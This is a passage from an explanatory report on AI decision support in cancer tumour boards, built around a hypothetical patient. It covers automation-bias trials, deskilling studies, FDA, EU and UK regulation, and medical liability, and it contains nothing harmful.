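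The distinction between information and recommendations is therefore useful, but Lawton and colleagues rely on it too heavily. With a recommendation, the board can at least see what it is being asked to accept, whereas a selection of facts can favour one treatment without anyone noticing, as Mrs Hall's summary does.

A tumour board could sensibly compromise by letting the AI recommend treatment only for types of case on which the hospital has tested it, and limiting it to facts with their dates for all others. The board would then know that any recommendation had some evidence behind it. Members would still need to hear, before the first case of the day, that they may reject a recommendation without proving it wrong. If Mrs Hall's oncologist says she wants a new kidney test first, that should be enough reason to wait for it.

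## Do clinicians catch the AI's errors?

An advisory role protects patients only if clinicians reject the AI's wrong recommendations and keep its correct ones. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject, and the mistaken override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject.

Suppose an AI recommends treatment for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 10% of them. The board catches 70% of the errors and overrides 5% of the sound recommendations:

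| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Board follows the AI | 855 | 30 |
| Board overrides the AI | 45 | 70 |

So the board misses 30 wrong recommendations. It also changes 45 sound plans, some for the worse and some to an equally good alternative. These totals don't measure how serious the consequences are. A full dose of capecitabine could kill Mrs Hall while her kidneys are failing, whereas a needless scan would take up an afternoon.

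A board could catch every error by rejecting every recommendation, but then the AI would be useless. Whether the AI helps also depends on how the board would have done alone, which the two rates don't measure. If the board finds a sound plan for all 70 patients for whom it catches an AI error, 30 to 75 of the 1,000 still get a worse plan than they could have had. The AI has helped if the board alone would have chosen badly for 100 patients, but it has made decisions worse overall if the board would have done so for only 20.

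The same board would seem to have worse judgement if the AI were more accurate. If the AI were wrong about only 2% of 1,000 patients, the board would catch 14 of the 20 errors and override 49 of the 980 sound recommendations. More than three-quarters of its overrides would then be mistakes, compared with 39% before, even though its members would be just as careful.

### Experiments with wrong advice

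To measure how often clinicians catch the AI's errors, researchers need cases in which they know its advice is wrong, and they usually plant the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, then about a year old. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

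Physicians offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered suggestions with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. If both groups did equally well on unaltered cases, the physicians offered planted errors still reached the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of the altered ones. That figure probably overstates how often physicians caught the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who never read a suggestion had no error to catch.

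The trial had no group working without AI, and the planted errors replaced good suggestions, so part of the gap may come from the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI advice, and reports that wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than that baseline.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from the AI's errors. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. As Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,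 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in a hospital-approved tool, and it is unclear how this affects the share of errors that doctors catch. Doctors may check everything else more closely once they notice one blunder, but they may stop checking after seeing 50 sound recommendations in a row.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an AI's own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions. After each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources, and could then revise their own answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025.

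Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which is a large benefit. The researchers report that physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 64.6% of the cases in which CORA was wrong. However, this percentage covers only 48 decisions. In another 44, the physician and CORA had both been wrong from the start, and no physician went on to find the right answer. The published counts make it possible to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

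| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

Physicians ended with the right answer in only 34% of the cases in which CORA was wrong. They ended with the wrong answer in 10% of the cases in which it was right, mostly because they kept their own mistaken answer. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying its answer. This doesn't show that a tumour board should copy its AI, because an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, whereas Mrs Hall's file lacks the most important fact.

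Clinicians often reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 US physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians managed patients better with GPT-4 than without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

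### Errors that nobody flags

In all these experiments, the AI gave an answer that a clinician could dispute, but an AI can also mislead by missing something. Researchers tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast-screening readers as they examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, the readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers look less carefully where the AI shows no prompt.

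Mrs Hall's situation is similar. The AI's summary does not warn the board about her kidneys, which may make members less likely to ask about them. An override rate would not capture this problem, because the board sees no recommendation about her kidneys that it could override.

Clinicians are not always influenced by what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and could not reliably tell them apart. This counts against the fear that doctors just copy an LLM's assessment. But if the chatbot had no detectable effect on doctors' decisions, the trial provides little evidence about whether they would have caught its errors.

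*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more favourable trial results for a tool that clinicians do use. In 9.1% of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, a pathologist who had made the wrong diagnosis without AI made the right one with it. Such improvements were more common than losses of accuracy. A pathologist can check an AI's suggestion by looking at the slide again, which is much easier than checking a treatment plan against a patient's whole history.

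### Does skill fade with routine use?

If a board relies on AI summaries for years, its members may also become worse at finding the important facts in a long record, and therefore at catching the AI's errors. The best evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on live video.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their four Polish centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

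This decline received wide attention, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but other differences between the patients could have lowered it. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

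*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The study counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
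| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was running. After the AI was removed, neither group's polyp detection differed significantly from its original level. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times the original odds, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below this range, though the two studies counted different growths. The result for inexperienced endoscopists is less certain because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

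A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI, and endoscopists who already had high rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. It also attributes the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced endoscopists, which is hard to reconcile with that group's average of 28 years of experience.

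Together, these studies suggest that polyp-detection software is unlikely to cause a large and general loss of skill, but they don't rule out a smaller one. They are weaker evidence about tumour boards, because an endoscopist with AI still has to look at the whole bowel, whereas a doctor who receives a summary may never open the original letters. A hospital could preserve the skill of working from those letters by having board members prepare some cases each month without AI.

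### Does a board do better than one clinician?

The wrong-advice experiments above tested individual clinicians, not tumour boards. The Danish and Norwegian simulation involved whole boards, but it measured how often they disagreed with a risk model, not how many of its errors they caught. Views on whether a board catches more errors than a single doctor therefore rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

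The main reason for optimism is that board members know different things. A radiologist may notice that the AI has misread a scan, and a pharmacist may notice an unsafe drug. Suppose three members each have a 40% chance of noticing an error. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices it is:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, or about 78%

But independence is a strong assumption. If all three members read the same AI summary, they will tend to miss the same things, and the board's chance of catching an error may be little better than 40%. In Mrs Hall's case, the chance would be close to zero unless someone looked beyond the summary.

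A member who notices an error must also speak up and persuade the others. If that happened only half the time, the board's catch rate would fall from 78% to 39%, slightly below that of one member deciding alone. A junior doctor may hesitate to contradict a senior surgeon who likes the AI's plan. Members may also stay silent because everyone else seems satisfied, or because each assumes that another has checked. The surgeon who spoke up for the bleeding patient changed the board's mind, but one example can't show how often dissent succeeds.

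Colleagues can also spread an AI's mistake. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same inaccurate advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) also notes this result. If a respected oncologist repeats the AI's recommendation as her own opinion, the rest of the board may take it as independent confirmation.

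A board that always gave way to an objection would have the opposite problem of rejecting too many sound plans. If each of three members independently objected to 5% of sound recommendations, and one objection were enough to block a plan, the board would wrongly override about 14% of them. In the example of 1,000 patients, it would change about 128 sound plans instead of 45. The board should therefore check an objection before changing the treatment.

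*Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams* (Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that teams use AI's suggestions to start a discussion. The article is a viewpoint about care teams in general, and it acknowledges a lack of empirical data. Researchers could collect some in a simulation by giving boards old cases with planted errors, including missing and outdated facts, and comparing the share of errors each board catches with the share its members catch working alone. They would need about 80 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of 70% to within ten percentage points, and more if decisions by the same board tended to be similar.

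### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is for clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on how people use automated advice, reports that this reduces over-reliance. But when Chanda and colleagues required every physician to answer first, the physicians still switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that the order matters less when the AI is usually right, but a tumour board's AI may be weakest on the complicated cases that most need discussion.

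The most direct evidence is for showing clinicians how uncertain the AI is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 (November 2025) with or without warnings. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, three of the six cases contained planted errors. The warnings showed ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score came from ratings by three LLMs from different families.

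Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. The method may also work better on planted errors than on an LLM's own. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answer, so other LLMs could easily disagree with it, but when an LLM makes its own mistake, the others may make it too. If all three received Mrs Hall's old kidney result, they would probably give capecitabine a green light.

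A green light could then do harm by persuading a cautious oncologist to stop checking for errors. Before using such a display, a hospital should test how often wrong recommendations, as well as right ones, receive a green light.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. Citations in CORA also had mixed effects. When physicians started with the wrong answer and CORA had the right one, they adopted CORA's answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When physicians started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one seemed to.

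The researchers did not randomly vary the sources, so a physician may sometimes have judged a source supportive because CORA's answer already seemed convincing. Even so, the result is a warning against treating citations as proof. An AI could cite a genuine guideline that recommends capecitabine for stage III colon cancer, and anyone who looked it up would find that it supports the plan but would not learn that Mrs Hall's kidney result is out of date.

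Physicians in the Pakistani trials still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had been trained, the trials can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people to form accurate expectations of a system's performance. Pan and colleagues would also train physicians to check how recent an AI's evidence is. The most useful training for a board might be to practise on its own past cases, some with planted errors, and then see which errors it missed.

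More time should help if members use it to check the records, but ten more minutes spent discussing the same faulty summary would not help Mrs Hall. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure strengthened the influence of AI advice on pathologists. However, the 44 physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, roughly four times as long as a typical British board discussion, and the planted errors still misled many of them. Doctors in Goh's later trial took longer with GPT-4 and did better, but the trial could not separate the benefit of the extra time from that of the AI.

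A board could also appoint a challenger whose job is to question the AI's recommendation, though none of these trials included one. The role might make dissent easier, because the challenger would be doing a job rather than defying a senior colleague. But a person who has to object to every plan may soon be ignored, or may talk the board out of good treatments. A narrower task seems more promising. Before the board accepts a recommendation, the challenger could name the fact that would make it unsafe, such as poor kidney function for capecitabine, and check the original records for it.

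## What do regulators require of an advisory tool?

A developer who calls a tumour board tool advisory may be able to keep it outside medical device law in the United States, but usually not in the European Union. The maker of a medical device often has to show a regulator or an independent assessor that the product is safe and works before selling it. If the software isn't a device, nobody outside the company has to check it, so the hospital must do its own testing.

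### Four criteria in US law

In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, explains how it interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software escapes the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
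2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

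The requirement for independent review comes closest to describing an advisory role, and the FDA judges whether software meets it largely by what the developer discloses. The agency recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data.

In two of the FDA's examples, whether software counts as a device depends on what it discloses to the clinician. Software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using the results of clinical studies is not a device, because the clinician can read the full studies, see which ones best match the patient and why the drugs are in that order, and check each drug's warnings. Software that ranks depression treatments in much the same way is a device, because it doesn't provide the full studies, identify which ones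 best match the patient or show the warnings.

The kidney result in Mrs Hall's file was out of date, not missing. The FDA's example of software for chronic lung disease would have helped her more, because the software shows the clinician the date of the daily step count it uses. The chemotherapy example does not mention a date, so a developer could follow it closely and still present Mrs Hall's old result without one.

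The law also requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA says that some developers may need to test this with users, but it does not generally require evidence that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could read its sources, but many still changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### When the software recommends only one treatment

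The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that its commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". It adds that the FDA did not invite public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The current text, from 29 January, makes a minor correction. Neither version is binding. *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) reports that Makary also promised a new framework for AI, so the policy may change again.

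Under the guidance, software can meet the third criterion if it offers a list of treatments, even a ranked one, but not if it gives a specific treatment instruction. However, the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other requirements. The software is still legally a device, and lawyers call the FDA's decision not to enforce the rules enforcement discretion.

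The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". For most patients with stage III colon cancer, several options are reasonable, including capecitabine or fluorouracil, alone or with oxaliplatin. Read literally, the policy would not cover a tool that proposed only capecitabine for Mrs Hall. But the FDA's examples are broader. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although more than one antibiotic would often be suitable. Another is software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a clinician must review, revise and finalise. A developer could reasonably argue that a chemotherapy plan is similar.

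Small differences in wording may also affect whether a tool counts as a device. The FDA says that software is not a device if it identifies a patient as belonging to the group for which a chemotherapy drug is approved, provided the clinician can review the basis for this. Software could therefore show the board that capecitabine is approved for patients like Mrs Hall, but it might be a device if it instructed the board to give her the drug. In a three-minute discussion, the board could easily treat both messages as the same advice.

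A developer could also avoid the problem by ranking three drugs instead of recommending one. This gives the board more to consider, but the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues suggests that it isn't necessarily safer. The FDA's distinction is a reasonable way to discourage directive software, but there is little evidence that it leads to better decisions.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

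The FDA's definition of automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act when the software gives no prompt, as Mrs Hall's board might do. The agency says the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. It therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device. Examples include an alarm for sepsis and a tool that uses a radiologist's report to advise on drug treatment for a suspected stroke.

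The evidence behind this part of the policy has been in dispute. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), about the previous guidance, a senator asked what evidence on automation bias the FDA had reviewed and whether it knew of any harm to patients. The passage on automation bias in the 2026 guidance cites one source, a 2004 conference paper. The newer experiments with planted errors support the concern about automation bias, but also suggest that urgency is only part of the problem.

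A tumour board tool would probably not count as urgent. Mrs Hall's chemotherapy can wait a few days for a blood test, even though the board may discuss her for only three minutes. The FDA considers the kind of decision the developer designed the software for, and expects the intended users to have enough time and training to examine the basis for its recommendations. It does not consider how many patients are on the hospital's list that afternoon, so a developer could formally meet this expectation with a tool that a busy board has no time to check.

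### How the US criteria apply to three tools

| Tool | Likely position in the United States | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A risk model that estimates the chance of recurrence within five years | The FDA probably would not enforce the device rules | Analysing scans, or using genetic data with no established relevance |
| A guideline matcher that lists suitable treatments | Not a device | Hiding the guideline, the patient's details or the reasons for the match |
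| An LLM that reads scans and proposes treatment | A device | Reading only the radiologist's written report might change the result |

These apply the guidance to typical products and are not FDA rulings. The closest example to the risk model is software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it, as long as a clinician reviews the estimate and the software uses accepted clinical information. But the agency would regulate a model that predicted a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours.

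The regulatory position is clearest for the guideline matcher. The FDA says that a similar tool for kidney failure is not a device. That tool lists treatment options, names the guideline, shows how the patient meets its criteria and reports missing information. The agency also exempts software that warns of dangerous drug interactions or of illnesses that make a drug unsafe, provided clinicians can see the basis for the warning. A warning about capecitabine and poor kidney function could qualify.

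An LLM that analyses scans is a device, however carefully the board reviews its output. One that reads only the radiologist's report may avoid being classed as a device on that ground, but clinicians must still be able to review the basis for its treatment proposal. An LLM that quotes the patient's records and names the edition of the guideline is more likely to meet this requirement than one that answers from its general training. The FDA does not extend its leniency to software whose diagnostic recommendation rests on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

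For molecular tumour boards, whether software counts as a device can depend on the form of the genetic data it receives. Software that reads a file of a patient's genetic variants and recommends treatments is a device, because the FDA counts the file as a pattern from laboratory equipment. If a clinician types in the result of an FDA-authorised test for mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters in some lung cancers, the software can list the approved drugs without being a device. Both tools might show the board the same list, but in the second case a regulated test has already interpreted the genetic data.

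Some functions of a product can be medical devices even if others are not. A system like TrustedMDT might have a treatment planner that is a device and a summary that isn't, so a hospital should ask about each function separately.

### European device law

Unlike US rules, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the trade association Snitem and Philips France, that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect unsafe drugs, interactions and excessive doses. The ruling concerned an earlier law, but it illustrates the difference, since the FDA can exempt software that gives much the same kind of warning.

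The current regulation puts devices in four classes, from class I for the lowest risk to IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

- The software is normally in class IIa.
- It is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention.
- It is in class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

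Rule 11 covers software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions, so a developer can't avoid it by removing the recommendation. A risk model and a guideline matcher for Mrs Hall's board would probably both be at least class IIa. An LLM that chose her chemotherapy could belong in a higher class, because the wrong drug could kill her. Under EU guidance on the rule, software that only informs a decision may be in a lower class than software that determines treatment. An advisory role can therefore reduce the requirements, but the tool is still subject to device law.

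A tool's exact class depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Simple storage or search software is generally not a medical device, but an LLM summariser is harder to classify because the facts it selects can influence treatment, even if the manufacturer describes the product as administrative.

### Oversight and logs under the AI Act

The manufacturer of a medical device in class IIa or higher needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. An AI system that is a medical device and needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024.

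| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (logging) | The developer | Build the system so that it automatically records events needed to identify risks and monitor its use |
| 14 (human oversight) | The developer | Design it so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and reject its output |
| 26 (deployers) | The hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs |

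Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse any output, but not that a clinician approve every one. Article 26 requires the hospital to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Mrs Hall's oncologist had to prove the AI wrong before rejecting capecitabine, the hospital would arguably not have given the oncologist enough authority.

Article 26 also makes the hospital responsible for the relevance of the data it supplies, as far as it controls them. A hospital that entered an old kidney result when it had a newer one might breach this duty. A breach would be less clear if the newer result were in another hospital's system, outside its control. The hospital using the AI must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The logs show what the software did, but not necessarily why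 the board accepted its advice.

In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) turn these duties into a ten-step plan for hospitals and apply it to an imaginary breast cancer system. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Breaching the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Their plan may overstate one burden by treating an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights as mandatory for high-risk AI. Article 27 of the Act requires this assessment only for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public services. A tumour board tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device does not need one under that article.

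### Which dates apply to medical AI?

Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals to prepare for August 2026, but the EU changed the timetable weeks after their paper appeared. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

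The 2028 date covers medical devices. The Act originally gave their makers until August 2027, so they gained one year. Device law already applies to tumour board tools that hospitals buy before 2028.

Some tools may avoid the new duties for longer. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes substantially. It adds that the law does not make clear what counts as substantial. This uncertainty matters for LLM products, whose developers may replace the underlying model every few months. A hospital could ask the developer to state in the contract whether it would treat a new model as a substantial change.

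A separate reform could remove many of the duties before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of regulated products. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted further rules saying so. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament had also wanted to put the AI requirements into device law during the Omnibus negotiations, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules.

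The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members want to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules suited to medical AI. They also want rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. The hospital rules are important because moving medical devices within the Act could otherwise remove the hospital's duties under Article 26 as well as the developer's.

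The committee's vote did not change the law. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and must then negotiate with the Council. Unless they agree on a change, the August 2028 date still applies to medical AI.

### The UK and China

Great Britain still regulates medical software mainly under rules from 2002, which follow older EU law. Software that applies an algorithm to a patient's data to guide treatment can be a medical device even if a clinician makes the treatment decision. However, some decision support falls into class I, where manufacturers generally declare compliance without an independent assessment. The same tool could therefore face a stricter check in the EU than in Great Britain.

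The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, set up a national commission in 2025 to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, sets out the commission's recommendations for a future framework. The existing device rules apply until the government changes them.

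China's 2022 trial rules for online medical care are more direct and prohibit AI software from replacing a doctor in providing care. The treating doctor must issue prescriptions personally, and AI may not generate them automatically. If Mrs Hall were an online patient in China, an AI could not send her capecitabine order to the pharmacy on its own. The rules do not make clear how closely a doctor must check an AI-drafted prescription before signing it, and they were not written for hospital tumour boards.

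EU data protection law is broader and, with some exceptions, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A prescription that goes out on Friday because nobody cancelled it could violate this right. If the oncologist reviews Mrs Hall's case and orders the drug, the decision is not solely automated, but a signature without real review might not be enough.

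### What the rules leave to the board

None of these rules covers how a group of clinicians should share oversight of an AI. The FDA refers to a health professional who can review the basis for a recommendation, but does not say whether one board member may do this for everyone or whether the treating clinician must repeat the review. The AI Act requires hospitals to assign people to oversight but does not specify how many members of a tumour board must read the original records.

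Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to check some AI outputs separately, but only when a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric features. No similar rule applies to AI advice on chemotherapy, so a hospital could count the agreement of eight board members as strong oversight even if all eight had read only the AI's summary.

The rules also don't specify when the board should see the AI's plan, how long members need to check it or whether silence counts as acceptance. It can even be unclear who the user is. The FDA defines a health professional as someone with a licence, registration or certification to provide care, which may exclude the coordinator who types in the question and displays the answer. If the pharmacist is the only person at Mrs Hall's board who can judge the proposed dose, the hospital needs to ensure the pharmacist sees the kidney result and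 its date, because no regulator requires this.

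## Who is liable when the AI's recommendation is followed or rejected?

If Mrs Hall took capecitabine and died, her family could consider suing the hospital, the oncologist who ordered the drug or the company that built the AI. No court in England or the United States appears to have decided a claim about a tumour board that followed or rejected an AI's advice, so lawyers have to predict the outcome from older cases on medical negligence, group decisions and defective products.

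### Who answers for a board's decision without AI?

A patient has to sue a tumour board's members or the hospital, because the board itself is not a company or a public body and so can't be sued. In England she would normally sue the NHS trust, which is vicariously liable for its staff, meaning it must pay for their negligence at work even if its managers did nothing wrong.

The most detailed advice on how members share responsibility comes from a 2007 Australian workshop of clinicians, lawyers, an insurer and patient groups. *Medicolegal implications of a multidisciplinary approach to cancer care* (Evans, Zorbas and colleagues, 2008) reports that the workshop agreed members who contribute to a recommendation share responsibility for it within their own expertise, even if they never meet the patient. A radiologist would be responsible for misreading Mrs Hall's scan but not for the dose of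 her chemotherapy. The treating clinician must make sure the board has complete and accurate information. This is expert opinion, not a court ruling, and Evans and colleagues knew of no negligence case against a team as opposed to individual clinicians or hospitals.

Boards had still not featured prominently in litigation 15 years later, according to *Medicolegal issues associated with multidisciplinary teams* (Gardner, 2023). The chapter also quotes a stricter view than the workshop's, that anyone present who doesn't voice dissent at least acquiesces in the decision. If a court accepted this view, a member who stayed silent while the board adopted the AI's plan could share responsibility for it.

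A cancer board can be wrong without anyone having been negligent. A case from Singapore came close to testing a board's judgement in court. According to Legal Wires, a multidisciplinary team at the National Cancer Centre thought that a patient might have neuroendocrine tumours at two sites in his pancreas. He had surgery, but tests on the removed tissue found no such tumours. He sued the surgeon and the centre, but not the team. The High Court dismissed the claim in *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* (2016), and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2017.

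Agreement within a group does not always protect its members, though. *The costs of avoidable injury from childhood cancer*, a review of British claims, points out that a board missing a core member lacks that member's expertise, and others may challenge its decision. A hospital that used an AI in place of an absent pharmacist would probably face the same criticism.

The hospital itself can also be at fault. In *Snow v Royal United Hospitals Bath NHS Trust*, the court ruled that failures of clinical governance, consent and surgical technique had caused severe nerve injuries in a man with rectal cancer (Ellis, 2023). That case concerned an operation, but a patient could make a similar allegation against a hospital that introduced an AI tool without testing it or training its staff.

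In the United States, a board member's liability depends on the state. Pope explains in *Curbside Consults* that most states allow a malpractice claim only against a clinician who has a treatment relationship with the patient. In Minnesota and a few other states, the test is whether the clinician could reasonably have foreseen that bad advice would cause harm. In *Warren v Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner phoned a hospital doctor, who advised against admitting her patient. The patient died of sepsis three days later. Minnesota's Supreme Court allowed the family's claim to proceed, although the doctor had never examined the patient or seen her records.

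Even in the stricter states, board members may still be liable. Pope lists reviewing the chart and taking a direct part in the care plan among the signs of a formal consultation, and tumour board members often do both. They are more involved than the on-call doctor in *California Affirms No Duty of Care Without Physician-Patient Relationship*, whose limited role created no legal duty.

### What does a patient have to prove?

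The basic elements of a negligence claim are similar in both countries. Holland-Frei Cancer Medicine's *Elements of Liability* (2003) lists them as a breach of duty, an injury, and proof that the breach caused the injury.

English courts assess a clinician's conduct with the Bolam test, from a case decided in 1957. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* explains that the court considers whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. That body can be a minority of the profession. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, courts have also been able to reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis.

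In American courts, a jury usually decides, with the help of expert witnesses, whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent specialist would have. Customary practice has traditionally carried great weight. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved one that gives courts more room to find a customary practice inadequate. This could eventually matter if doctors were slow to adopt an AI that had proved better than they were.

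Neither test makes the clinician liable just because the AI turned out to be right or wrong. The court considers what a competent clinician would have done with the information available, including information the clinician should have looked for.

| | Clinicians follow the AI | Clinicians reject the AI |
|---|---|---|
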